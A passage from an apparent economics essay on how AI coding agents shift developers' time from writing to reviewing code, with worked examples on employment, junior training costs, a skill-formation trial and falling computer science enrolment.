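Developers' work can change a lot even when the number of jobs doesn't. In an invented example, an agent writes most of the code, but checking takes twice as long.

| Hours for the same output | Without an agent | With an agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Writing code | 16 | 4 |
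| Reviewing and testing | 8 | 16 |
| Deciding what to build, planning and support | 16 | 16 |
| **Total** | **40** | **36** |

Writing falls from 40% of the developer's time to 11%, and checking rises from 20% to 44%. But productivity rises by only 11%, so by the formula above, employment would fall by 5% if *e* = 0.5 or rise by 5% if *e* = 1.5.

The few studies of how developers spend their time partly support this account. In METR's trial with early-2025 tools, screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less time writing code and looking up information, and more time giving the AI instructions, waiting for it and reviewing its work. Chen and Stratton also found that reviews took longer after firms adopted agents.

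Autocomplete seems to have had a different effect. In research cited by Daniotti and colleagues, AI let senior developers spend more of their time coding and less on coordination. A developer who can solve a problem with AI may not need to ask a colleague for help. Agents could reduce this coordination too, but they also produce far more code for people to check. Nobody seems to have measured how developers using agents from late 2026 divide their time.

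The US government's list of developers' tasks already emphasises designing software and meeting clients. Crane and Soto found the list misleading because people in the job report doing a lot of coding. Agents may make the list more accurate by taking over some of that coding. New postings are concentrated in senior roles, which also fits a shift towards supervision, since employers want people who can tell whether the code is right.

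### Who will maintain the systems later

Firms that hire fewer juniors now may have fewer experienced developers later. Suppose a country has 900,000 developers with 30-year careers, so 30,000 enter and 30,000 retire each year. If entry falls by 20% for five years and then recovers, the country ends up with 30,000 fewer developers, or about 3%. But ten years after the fall began, there are 20% fewer people with five to ten years of experience, so a firm might struggle to find someone to take over an old payroll system.

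Agents also raise the cost of training junior developers. Suppose a junior costs a firm $100,000 a year and does simple work worth $90,000, so training costs the firm $10,000. If an agent can do the same work for $20,000, keeping the junior costs $80,000 more than using the agent. A rival may also hire the developer away as soon as the training pays off. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others do the training, even if all will need experienced developers later.

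Juniors who do get hired may learn less if they rely on AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 mostly junior developers had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster and scored 50% on a test afterward, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults, a skill people need to check an agent's work. Participants who asked the AI to explain ideas did better than those who let it write the code. The trial was small and tested people shortly after a single task, so it doesn't show what happens over several years of work.

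Enrolment in US computer science programmes has fallen recently, and students seem to be responding to the weak job market. The field had grown quickly before that, so part of the fall may be a correction.

Fewer students could make it easier for each graduate to find a job, but most people who start a four-year degree in 2026 will graduate in 2030, when demand for developers may be very different. If job postings keep recovering, firms could be short of new developers just as they want to hire more. If AI agents become reliable enough to handle most maintenance, firms will need fewer experienced developers, and having fewer graduates may do little harm.

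A shortage should raise the pay of developers who can maintain difficult systems, which would give firms a reason to train more of them. But this would be slow, because experience takes years to build. An organisation can depend on old code for decades after it stops training people to understand it, as has happened with COBOL, whose programmers are now retiring.
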